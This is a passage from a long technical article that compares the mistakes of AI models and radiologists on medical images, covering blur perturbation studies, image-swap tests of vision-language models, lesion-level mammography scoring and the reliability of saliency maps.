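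Adding the AI's positives to the radiologists' would therefore find 66 more cancers and raise 25 more false alarms. That ratio looks so favorable only because half of the women in the study had cancer. If the same rates applied to 10,000 women of whom 50 had cancer, the AI would find about 7 cancers that the radiologists missed and raise about 550 additional false alarms.

The Singapore figures show a similar trade-off. With the AI's output available, consultants had a sensitivity of 70.5% and a false alarm rate of 3.0%. Counting every positive from either a consultant or the AI would raise the sensitivity to about 86% and the false alarm rate to about 11%.

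Radiologists could also catch more cancers without AI by lowering their decision threshold. To show that the AI contributes something more, a study has to compare radiologists and AI together with radiologists alone who raise as many false alarms. The Seoul study can't support that comparison because it doesn't report how many false alarms the radiologists raised among all 454 women without a recurrence.

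### Sorting mistakes by kind

Lists of missed cases don't show why readers missed them. Two readers may miss the same fracture for different reasons. One may overlook the crack, while the other may see it but take it for a normal line in the bone. Error consistency would count the two misses as agreement.

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tried to classify mistakes by kind. They collected 50 difficult cases, each with an X-ray, CT or MRI image and a single correct diagnosis. Four qualified radiologists scored 83% on average, and four trainees scored 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of five general-purpose AI models, scored 30%.

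Datta and colleagues then examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Their classification has three main groups, which they illustrate with mistakes by GPT-5.

| Kind of mistake | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The model overlooks a visible sign | It did not report the swollen end of a ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder |
| Perceptual | The model reports a sign that is not there | It described many cysts in normal kidneys |
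| Perceptual | The model puts a sign in the wrong place | It recognised a cyst in the chest but did not locate it in the heart |
| Interpretive | The model draws the wrong conclusion from a sign | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocation of the wrong joint |
| Interpretive | The model settles on a diagnosis too early | It diagnosed one brain disease from a single affected area and missed another |
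| Communication | The diagnosis contradicts the description | It described overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal |

Datta and colleagues also identified biases that can contribute to any of these mistakes. GPT-5 tended to diagnose unusual chest images as common emergencies such as pneumonia. They think this is probably because public collections of training images contain many examples of those emergencies.

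This classification could help indicate whether a model disagreed with a radiologist because it failed to extract a feature that the radiologist used (a perceptual mistake) or because it extracted the feature but misinterpreted it or gave it too little weight (an interpretive mistake). However, a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Datta and colleagues describe the patterns as observed tendencies and do not claim to have established the mechanisms. They applied the classification only to the AI models, so it can't show whether radiologists make different kinds of mistakes.

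Newer models have done much better on the same cases. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025, and an average of 57% over three runs with a different setup. Gemini also correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a bowel obstruction in which one segment slides into another. In its written reasoning, Gemini located the appendix and described the surrounding swelling.

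It is less certain that Gemini surpassed the trainees. The original paper gives the trainees' overall accuracy as 45%, but its separate results for CT, MRI and X-ray imply about 56%. If the higher figure is correct, Gemini was less accurate than the trainees in the first test and about as accurate in the second.

The second version of the benchmark has 200 cases and also asks respondents how confident they are in each answer. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, while the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

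The strongest models, led by Gemini 3 Pro, were nearly as accurate as the radiologists. Comparing errors would be more informative if accuracy were equal, because unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. But the published scores are totals, so they can't show whether the models and the radiologists failed on the same cases. The Decoder reports that the research team has announced a full paper with a new classification of errors.

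Several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. A method that combines their judgements with radiologists' by picking the more confident diagnosis would often choose a model's mistake over a radiologist's hesitant but correct answer. It would then lose the benefit of models and radiologists making mistakes on different cases.

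## Can altering the image show which features cause the disagreement?

In the invented mammogram study, a researcher could find out what the model relies on by covering the hospital's name. The model could then only guess, so its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the reader's would stay at 80%. Covering the mass instead would sharply lower the reader's accuracy and leave the model's unchanged. Counting errors can't show which feature each relies on, but covering a feature can, because the researcher chose what to remove and can trace any change in the answers to it.

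A *perturbation* is a controlled change of this kind, which removes or alters known information in an image. Experiments with distorted photographs of everyday objects also use perturbations. The main medical example is a study of blurred mammograms by Makino and colleagues at New York University, released as a preprint in 2020 and in a revised version in 2022. The two versions report much the same results but interpret them differently.

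### Blurring 720 examinations

Any image can be broken down into waves of light and dark, from broad ones that span the whole breast to fine ones that repeat several times per millimetre. Makino and colleagues used a Gaussian low-pass filter, which splits the image into these waves, weakens the fine ones and puts the image back together. The share of each wave that remains is

exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D is the wave's frequency and D₀ is the cutoff that sets the severity of the blur. A wave at the cutoff frequency keeps 61% of its strength, and one at twice that frequency keeps 14%.

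The study used nine blur severities: no blur, and eight filters with cutoff wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 mm on the breast. Even the strongest filter is quite local, equivalent to averaging each point with its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.6 mm. That is enough to make a tiny speck of calcium fade into the background, but a mass 10 mm across keeps its overall shape and mainly loses the sharpness of its edge.

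Makino and colleagues altered existing images because they wanted to describe exactly what they had removed. Images from a different hospital would have been a more realistic test, but they would have differed from the originals in many unknown ways.

Ten radiologists each read the same 720 examinations and decided whether each breast contained cancer. They saw each examination only once, at a randomly chosen severity, because remembering the sharp version could affect how they judged the blurred one. Earlier test images don't affect a network's output, so five networks analysed every examination at all nine severities. Makino and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second network design and reached the same conclusions.

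### Isolating the effect of the blur

Each radiologist supplied only a ninth of the possible combinations of examination and severity. If one radiologist calls a sharp image cancer and another calls a blurred copy harmless, the cause could be the blur or a difference between the two people. Makino and colleagues separated these influences with a statistical model:

probability of answering "cancer" = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

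The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| b | How suspicious this type of lesion generally looks |
| μ | How much more or less suspicious this particular breast looks |
| γ | The effect of this severity of blur on this type of lesion |
| ν | This reader's or network's own tendency with this type of lesion |

Suppose b is −0.5, μ is 1.2 and ν is 0.3. Without blur, γ is 0, the sum is 1.0 and the probability of answering "cancer" is 73%. If γ is −1 for a particular blur, the sum falls to 0 and the probability to 50%. Estimating γ from all the readings together shows the effect of the blur after accounting for the difficulty of the case and the habits of the reader.

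A negative γ means the blur makes cancer seem less likely, which Makino and colleagues call a loss of *predictive confidence*. This doesn't necessarily make the answers less accurate. Suppose a radiologist says "cancer" for 70% of breasts with cancer and 20% of those without, and blur lowers these figures to 60% and 10%. The radiologist is now more reluctant to say "cancer" but separates the two groups as well as before, much as if the decision threshold had risen.

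The study therefore also measured *class separability*, or how far apart the answers were for breasts with and without cancer. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the share of each group that falls above a score and takes the largest difference found at any score. For yes-or-no answers, the statistic equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so in the example it is 0.5 both before and after the blur.

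### Calcium specks and soft tissue

Makino and colleagues analysed microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions separately. Radiologists look for different things in each. Microcalcifications appear as tiny white specks that radiologists often have to zoom in to see. Soft tissue lesions are larger and less sharply localised. This group combined masses, asymmetries (dense areas in only one breast) and architectural distortions (places where the tissue is pulled out of shape).

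| | Microcalcifications | Soft tissue lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Confidence and separability fell | Almost no change |
| Networks trained on sharp images | Confidence and separability fell | Confidence and separability fell |
| Networks trained on blurred images | Both still fell, by slightly less | Confidence fell less and separability did not fall |

For microcalcifications, radiologists' separability declined under mild blur and then levelled off. The networks' separability hardly changed at first and then declined under severe blur. The preprint took this as evidence that radiologists and networks used different fine details. The 2022 version withdraws that conclusion and calls the result inconclusive, because both were sensitive to blur.

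The result is clearer for soft tissue lesions, where blur made the networks worse at recognising cancer but had almost no effect on the radiologists. The networks must therefore have relied on something in the images that the radiologists didn't need. The 2022 version suggests that this may be related to networks' tendency to favour texture over shape, although the experiment didn't test the two separately.

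This difference disappeared when Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of lesion. They describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups vanishes or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The following invented numbers show how this can happen, using the number of cancers out of 30 of each type that go undetected because of blur.

| | Microcalcifications | Soft tissue lesions | All 60 cancers |
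|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologists** | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| **Networks** | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that radiologists and networks depend equally on fine detail. In fact, blur affects the radiologists more on one type of lesion and the networks more on the other. (Statisticians often reserve the term "Simpson's paradox" for cases where all the subgroups point the same way and the total doesn't, so this is closer to ordinary cancellation.)

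### Loss of information or an unfamiliar picture?

A network trained only on sharp mammograms may do badly on a blurred one either because the blur removed useful evidence or because the network has never seen such an image. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a trade-off, because a perturbation that removes information effectively may also introduce artifacts that could themselves change the network's output.

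Training new networks on blurred mammograms helps separate these explanations, because their training then includes blur. On microcalcifications, the new networks still did worse as the blur increased, so the fine detail must have contained information needed for the task. On soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. Makino and colleagues conclude that most of the original drop in performance came from the mismatch between training and test images.

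This weakens the main finding somewhat. The original networks did rely on fine detail in the sense that removing it changed their answers. But part of the change may have been caused by the unusual smoothness of the blurred images rather than by the loss of a sign of cancer. Retraining also can't settle which features the original networks used, because a network trained on blurred images may have learned different ones.

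*Anatomy of a failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to networks that detect tumours in prostate tissue, but did not include human readers. Some networks were trained on colour images of stained tissue and others on infrared images, which record the tissue's chemical make-up. Oh and colleagues first removed waves of different frequencies from the test images. The finest waves accounted for 51% of the networks' total response for stained tissue, while the broadest accounted for more than 70% for infrared images.

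They then trained new networks on images with less and less spatial detail, until each image was a single uniform colour or chemical spectrum. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on stained tissue, but by less than 0.5% on infrared images. Because the two methods gave consistent results here, it is fairly certain that the infrared networks gained almost nothing from the layout of the tissue. In the mammogram study, the two methods gave different results for soft tissue lesions, because the original networks used fine detail but new ones could classify the lesions without it.

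### Blurring inside and outside the suspicious regions

To find out where in the images the networks were using fine detail, Makino and colleagues asked seven radiologists to read 120 of the examinations without blur. When radiologists judged that a breast contained cancer, they drew up to three boxes, each about 250 pixels square, around the most suspicious areas on each view. Makino and colleagues then tested the networks trained on sharp images with versions blurred inside the boxes, outside them, or everywhere.

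For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes reduced separability about as much as mild blur everywhere, so the networks were mostly using fine detail in the places that radiologists found suspicious. With stronger blur, the effect of blurring the inside levelled off, while blurring the outside continued to reduce separability. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside reduced separability about as much as blurring everything, and blurring the inside reduced it much less, so the networks seem to have used detail scattered across the breast.

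The comparison is uneven, however, because the area outside the boxes is much larger than the area inside. Three boxes cover fewer than 200,000 pixels of a mammogram that typically has several million. Blurring the outside therefore changes far more of the picture and makes far more of it unlike the images the network was trained on. A fairer control would blur boxes of the same size elsewhere in the breast.

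Cancers that the radiologists missed are also a problem. The radiologists drew boxes only on breasts that they judged to have cancer, and the methods section doesn't explain how the study handled the other breasts. If a missed cancer had no box, the region "outside" the boxes would have included the cancer itself. Blurring that region could then have lowered the network's score even if the network used exactly the features that a radiologist would look for.

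### Was the fine detail spurious?

In the preprint, Makino and colleagues called the fine detail that the networks used for soft tissue lesions "clearly spurious". They reasoned that since blur did not affect radiologists, other features must work without fine detail. In the 2022 version, they dropped this claim and concluded only that radiologists and networks use different features.

The revision is right, because the fact that blur did not change the radiologists' judgements shows only that they don't need the detail it removes. If most cancerous masses have both a dense centre and a ragged edge, blur will affect a network that relies on the edge but not a radiologist who relies on the centre. Anyone who can use the centre doesn't need the edge, but the edge is still a real sign of cancer and can be just as informative.

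To explain the result, the preprint proposes that the networks rely on the borders of lesions, while radiologists make more use of the bright areas inside. The margin of a mass is not a spurious feature, since radiologists recognise and name it too, but it could be a fragile one. The preprint points out that dense breast tissue often hides the borders, so a network that depends on them might fail in women with denser breasts than those in the training set.

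The border explanation also doesn't fit the second experiment very well. If a radiologist draws a box around a mass, most of the mass's border should be inside the box, yet blurring the inside did relatively little harm. Makino and colleagues left the explanation out of the 2022 version, but a news item published by the Association of American Universities presents as established that radiologists relied mainly on "brightness and shape". The experiment can't show this, because it removed only fine detail and didn't alter brightness or shape separately.

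Other studies suggest that fine detail in medical images can be useful. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) removed the coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies) from mammograms, which is roughly the opposite of blurring. Thirty-four radiologists viewed the filtered images, some of which came from women who would develop cancer two to three years later but had no visible lesion yet. Two of the four filters significantly improved the radiologists' ability to recognise these women's mammograms as abnormal. This supports the idea that information about cancer can be spread across the breast, outside any region a radiologist would mark.

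However, the filters that removed waves below 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field helped, while the one with a cutoff of 1 cycle per degree reduced overall performance, so the benefit may partly be chance. The "fine detail" was also much coarser than in the New York blurring study. For a life-sized mammogram viewed from 60 cm, 1.5 cycles per degree corresponds to waves about 7 mm long, whereas the strongest blur in that study had a cutoff of 4 mm. So the results don't establish that the detail used by the networks was informative.

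Evidence about networks comes from chest X-rays. Developers usually shrink these images before analysis, which discards fine detail. *Preservation of High Frequency Content for Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Classification* (McIntosh, 2022) describes a way to restore some of this detail without enlarging the image, and several networks became more accurate with it. But a gain on images from the same collection could come from real signs of disease or from false cues found throughout the collection.

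Oh and colleagues had a better reason to call a feature spurious. When the images contained spatial detail, their infrared networks did about 5% better on the training set but no better on new patients, so what the networks learned from the detail did not help outside the training set. The equivalent test for the mammogram networks would check whether the fine detail they use still predicts cancer at another hospital.

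### How secure is the soft tissue result?

Of the 1,440 breasts in the study by Makino and colleagues, 62 had cancer, and only 30 of these had malignant soft tissue lesions. Ten radiologists read each of these lesions once, giving 300 readings, or about 33 at each severity of blur. If radiologists detect 60% of such cancers, a sample of 33 readings has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a moderate drop in detection from blur could easily have gone unnoticed.

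Finding no effect at any of the eight blur severities is more convincing than finding none at a single severity, but every comparison depends on the same 30 cancers and the same 33 or so unblurred readings. If the radiologists happened to do badly on those unblurred readings, the blurred ones would look better by comparison. The method used to fit the statistical model also treats the uncertainties in the model's terms as unrelated, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

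*The impact of simulated motion blur on lesion detection performance* (Abdullah, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) found that simulating the blur caused by a patient moving during the X-ray significantly reduced the detection of lesions. The seven observers read 62 cases with malignant masses, about twice as many soft tissue cancers as in the New York study. Detection of masses was no worse with 1.5 mm of movement than with 0.7 mm, so the effect may level off quickly. Motion blur isn't identical to Gaussian blur, but the result makes it less likely that radiologists are completely unaffected by lost detail.

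Radiologists may also have been unable to see the mildest blur. In *What is the minimum amount of simulated breast movement required*, Ma, Aspin and colleagues (2015) found that Gaussian blur becomes visible at about 0.4 mm of simulated movement. Makino and colleagues note that only three of their filters are below 0.4 mm and that their conclusions hold without those three. But their filters are measured by wavelength, while the 0.4 mm threshold is a distance of movement. A filter with a wavelength of 0.4 mm spreads each point by a standard deviation of only about 0.06 mm, roughly the width of one pixel, so the blur from more than three of the filters may have been invisible.

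The networks are also old, with designs from 2019. Newer systems often build on a *foundation model*, a large network trained on many images for general use, which converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A simpler classifier then makes the diagnosis from the embedding. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) argues that these embeddings lose information about small lesions. If that is also true for mammograms, a newer system might be less sensitive to blur than the 2019 networks because its embeddings would already lack the fine detail. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with radiologists and newer networks, so the result for soft tissue lesions remains a reasonable hypothesis about two older designs.

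### Does the model use the image at all?

Blurring an image can show which features a model uses only if the model's answer depends on the image. A vision-language model's answer may not, because a question such as "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" names a disease, and the model can answer from how common that disease is. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by changing the image while keeping the question the same.

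The study tested five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and an image classifier that received only the X-ray. The main set had 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Each X-ray appeared in its original form and, depending on the type of question, with up to eight alterations.

| Alteration | Measure |
|---|---|
| Swap in another patient's X-ray with the same label for the disease | *Unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR): the share of correct answers that stay the same |
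| Swap in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label | *Opposite-label flip rate* (OFR): the share of correct answers that change |
| Black out the region that a radiologist marked as showing the disease | *Causal grounding rate* (CGR): the share of correct answers that change |
| Black out an equal area in a corner, or at a matching position, usually the mirror image | *Irrelevant-mask stability* (IS): the share of correct answers that stay the same |
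| Remove the X-ray, or replace it with random noise or a photograph of a cat | The share of correct answers that stay the same |

A model might change its answer whenever it receives a new picture, whatever the picture shows. To allow for this, Lotfinia and colleagues subtract the changes under the same-label swap from the changes under the opposite-label swap. They call the result the *swap specificity premium* (SSP):

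SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

A model that always gives the same answer has an SSP of 0, and one that perfectly follows the label of the new image has an SSP of 100. The *grounding specificity premium* (GSP) applies the same correction to the blacked-out regions:

GSP = CGR − (100 − IS)

This adds the control that the blurring study lacked by comparing the marked region with an area of the same size elsewhere. The table gives the results as percentages, with GSP calculated for the matching position.

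| System | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP | CGR | GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 17.5 | 4.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 33.5 | 18.2 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 40.0 | −8.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
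| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 72.2 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Mistral changed its answer about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite one, though its CGR and GSP come from only 25 answers. Both were less accurate than MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an image. Because LLaVA-Med's answers don't depend on any visual features, its disagreements with a radiologist can't show which features it uses.

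Gemma, Qwen, MedGemma-1.5 and the image classifier used the X-ray, although they kept about half of their correct answers when its label was reversed. All the systems' classifications were the same on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital.

Removing the image entirely was less informative than swapping it. When Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 received noise or the cat, they either declined to answer or answered "no" to every question about whether a disease was present, so their accuracy depended on how many of the correct answers were "no". The drop in accuracy would therefore reflect a model's default answer more than how it uses an X-ray.

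### Which part of the X-ray mattered?

If a model's answer changes to match the label of the new X-ray, it must depend on something in the image, but not necessarily on the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays only on the label of the disease in question, so other diseases, medical devices and the type of machine could differ. A model that recognises a collapsed lung only by the chest drain will also often change its answer when the label changes. Restricting the comparison to X-rays taken from the same direction left SSP clearly above zero for the systems that used the image, but did not remove other differences such as drains.

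Blacking out the region where the radiologist marked disease is a more specific test. For all four systems that used the image, this changed more correct answers than blacking out an equal area elsewhere, so at least some of their answers depended on that region. The difference was small for Qwen and the image classifier.

The classifier followed the labels of swapped images better than any other system, but only 6.3% of its correct answers changed when the marked region was removed. It may use real signs of disease elsewhere in the chest, or false cues such as tubes. Signs of an enlarged heart, for example, can extend beyond a single box. Some patients also had several marked regions for the same disease, and each test covered only one.

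A yes-or-no answer also hides changes in confidence. If covering the region lowers the classifier's confidence from 91% to 60%, the region clearly mattered, but the answer is still "yes" and CGR does not count it. Consistent with this, the classifier's average confidence was 91% for correct answers that stayed the same when the region was covered and 69% for those that changed. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in the other systems and concluded that high confidence doesn't show that an answer depends on the marked region. That is true, but answers that start close to the threshold also change more easily. Comparing confidence before and after covering the region would show more than counting changed answers.

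### Radiologists with the same regions covered

Two radiologists answered the same questions about 200 X-rays, 100 of which showed the disease in question. They also judged versions of those 100 with regions blacked out. The "accurate box" column includes only 50 cases where Radiologist A later judged that the marked box covered the main location of the disease.

| | Accuracy | CGR, all boxes | CGR, accurate boxes |
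|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist A** | 86% | 38% | 62% |
| **Radiologist B** | 82% | 13% | 24% |
| **Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5** | At most 73% | 21–28% | 19–36% |

Both radiologists were more accurate than every system, mainly because the systems that used the image wrongly flagged 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the disease. But the models' reliance on the marked regions was between that of the two radiologists. The radiologists differed so widely from each other that CGR gives no reason to think these models depend unusually little on the marked regions.

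The gap between the radiologists may not reflect the features they normally use. Lotfinia and colleagues asked them to give their best judgement from the rest of the image when a rectangle hid the region they needed, and people can follow that instruction in different ways. Every X-ray with a black rectangle also showed the disease. The radiologists didn't know this, but one who suspected it could have treated the rectangle itself as a sign of disease and answered "yes" whenever one appeared.

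Accuracy can be misleading when every image in a test set shows the disease. On 80 such X-rays, three radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes". Someone who looked only at the cases where the model and a radiologist disagreed would find that the model was right every time, and might conclude that it had detected signs the radiologists missed.

Neither this study nor the blurring study altered individual discordant cases to find the cause of each disagreement. Lotfinia and colleagues did ask two radiologists to judge the likely cause in 22 cases, nearly all confident mistakes by Gemma or the image classifier. The options included an ambiguous case, poor image quality and a misleading feature. The radiologists chose the same cause for only 7 of the 22, hardly more than chance would produce. Where a radiologist suspected a misleading feature,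 such as a tube, an experimenter could have covered it and checked whether the model then answered correctly.

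## Do readers and models use the same parts of the image?

Blacking out part of an X-ray can show whether an answer depends on that part, but researchers more often compare where a reader and a model each locate the disease. One of the three kinds of record they use for this is the *saliency map*, a computed estimate of how much each pixel influenced a model's answer, usually displayed as a heatmap.

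| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marks drawn by a reader | Where the reader thinks the disease is | Anything else in the image that influenced the reader |
| Eye tracking | Where the reader's eyes pointed, and for how long | Whether the reader used what was there |
| A model's saliency map or marked lesion | Places that a calculation links to the model's score | Which property of that place mattered |

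A radiologist and a model can mark the same mass even if the radiologist relies on its margin and the model on its brightness, so agreement on location doesn't show that they use the same features. Marking different locations is better evidence that they use different features, provided that the records of which parts of the image each one used are accurate.

### Scoring breasts and scoring lesions

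Readers of screening mammograms decide which women to recall for more tests. *Breast-level scoring* counts a recall as correct if the breast contains cancer, even if the reader or tool located the cancer in the wrong place. *Lesion-level scoring* also requires the reader or tool to mark the cancer itself.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) compared human readers with an AI tool in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, using mammograms of 600 women from a UK quality assurance scheme. The 1,258 readers were radiologists, specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians. The AI tool was Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which the Seoul study also used. Lunit funded the work but, according to the paper, had no involvement in producing it.

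Of the 1,200 breasts, 318 contained cancer, with 328 lesions in total. Radiologists had outlined each lesion using the biopsy records. A lesion counted as found if a reader or the AI placed a mark inside its outline and gave that mark a score high enough for recall.

| | Average reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breasts with cancer recalled (of 318) | 278 (87.5%) | 282 (88.7%) |
| Lesions found (of 328) | 273 (83.2%) | 287 (87.5%) |

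In five breasts with eight lesions between them, the AI's score was high enough for recall, but it failed to locate four of the lesions. It located a fifth, a 17 mm area of distorted tissue, but gave it a score of 7, below the recall threshold of 10. Its highest score in that breast was 15, for an area behind the nipple that hardly any reader had marked. Of the 636 people who read the case, 91% found the cancer.

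At breast level, those readers and the AI were all correct about this woman, so error consistency would count the case as agreement. But they would have recalled her because of different places in the breast.

The published counts imply that the AI found none of the cancer in three of the five breasts. In the other two, it found at least one lesion and missed another. Taib and colleagues point out that a mark outside the outline could also be on a cancer that nobody had biopsied.

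Three out of 282 correct recalls is only about 1%, and human readers also recalled breasts without finding any of the cancer in them. The average reader missed 55 lesions but failed to recall only 40 breasts, a difference of 15. There were ten more lesions than breasts, so additional lesions in the same breast can explain at most ten of those 15 misses. The average reader must therefore have recalled about five breasts without finding any of the cancer.

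The AI failed to locate 13 of the 328 lesions. These were hard for people too, with a median human error rate of 62.6%, compared with an average of about 17% for all lesions. This is evidence that the same lesions are hard for people and the AI, but not that both use the same features.

Of the 41 lesions the AI missed, it had located 28 but scored them below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 4.5, which gave the AI the same specificity as the average reader, recovered 11 of these. So for most of its misses, the AI had responded to something in the right place, but not strongly enough.

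### Cancers that two radiologists had missed

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) covers 729 women with cancer. Two radiologists in an Australian screening programme had reported each woman's previous mammogram as normal. Expert reviewers, who knew about the later diagnosis, re-examined those mammograms and concluded that 188 of the cancers had been visible and should have prompted a recall.

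The study tested two neural networks, GMIC and GLAM, which produce saliency maps as part of their design. GMIC detected 83% of the 188 missed cancers and about 90% of the others, while GLAM detected 80% and 87%, respectively. Jiang and colleagues suggest that adding GMIC to the two radiologists could catch more than 80% of the cancers they would both miss.

That conclusion holds only if the networks read the earlier mammograms. The paper doesn't specify which ones they read, but the results suggest the later ones. GMIC detected 89% of the cancers that reviewers couldn't see on the earlier mammogram even when they knew the diagnosis. That rate would be extraordinary on the earlier images but unsurprising on the later ones, where the screening programme had found the cancer. If the networks did read the later images, the study shows only that cancers radiologists had once overlooked were still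 slightly harder for the networks to detect later.

Two radiologists also drew boxes around the cancers in 856 cases, including these 729. They had the pathology reports and knew that every case contained cancer, but they still disagreed about the location in 54 cases. GMIC agreed with at least one of them in 47 of the 54, and GLAM in 45. Matching at least one of two radiologists who disagree is easier than matching a particular one. Boxes from a third radiologist would have shown how often a person matches at least one of them.

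The abstract also reports how similar the saliency maps were to the radiologists' boxes, but the formulas and the table of results compare GMIC's maps with GLAM's. One formula compares histograms of pixel values, which record how many pixels are bright but not where they are. Two maps that highlight opposite corners of a mammogram could therefore get a perfect score on that measure.

### How a saliency map is computed

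The simplest saliency map uses much the same calculation as training, but the program keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the score would change if each *pixel* changed slightly. This rate of change is called the *gradient*:

map value for a pixel = ∂(score) / ∂(pixel)

Suppose a model scores an image with two pixels, a and b, as 3a + 0.5b. Brightening a by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while brightening b by 0.1 raises it by only 0.05. The map would give a the value 3 and b the value 0.5. In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of very small changes. If the network's score for cancer is already near its maximum, a small change to an important pixel may hardly affect the score, so the map can understate that pixel's importance.

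Grad-CAM, a popular method in medical imaging, works with larger areas:

1. Take the last convolutional layer of the network, which consists of many small grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in different parts of the image.
2. Calculate how much the score for the disease would rise if the values in each grid rose, and use the average as that grid's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add them together, and set any negative totals to zero.
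4. Stretch the result to the size of the original image.

The result is a blurry patch of colour. To get sharper pictures, some researchers use Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient for each pixel but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this sharp map by the blurry one.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputing the map at each step. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change substantially.

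Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same picture even when all the weights were random. Some other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients over a series of progressively stronger versions of the image. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomised, but the pixels it marked as raising or lowering the score no longer matched those in the original map.

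In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to memorise randomly shuffled labels for the training images. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, but its Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps that failed its tests to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. The comparison matters for mammograms because a mass has an outline. If a Guided Backpropagation map highlights the ragged margin of a mass, a radiologist may conclude that the network uses the margin, but the map might highlight it for any network, including one that relies on the hospital's name.

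*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) concludes that whether a method passes the test depends on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is accurate either, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new type of network, found that its maps changed greatly, and inferred that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can rule out some methods, but it can't support that inference.

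### When a map doesn't match the expert's marks

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven kinds of saliency map with radiologists' marks in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays, and these outlines served as the reference standard. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which provided a human-human baseline. The study used two measures:

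- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area that two outlines share, divided by the area that either covers. If a radiologist outlines 10 square centimetres and a map highlights those 10 and another 20, the IoU is 10/30, or 0.33.
- *Hit rate* is the share of X-rays on which the most strongly highlighted point falls inside the radiologist's outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average IoU was about 25% below the human baseline and its hit rate about 30% below. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, its IoU was about 75% below the baseline. It did better than the radiologists on two findings, both of which make part of the lung look denser.

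The match may be poor because the network relied on the wrong parts of the X-ray, or because Grad-CAM misidentified the parts it used. Saporta and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's low resolution may be the cause, because the method stretches a grid of 14 by 14 squares over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Each square covers about 140 pixels in each direction, which is too coarse to trace a small nodule.

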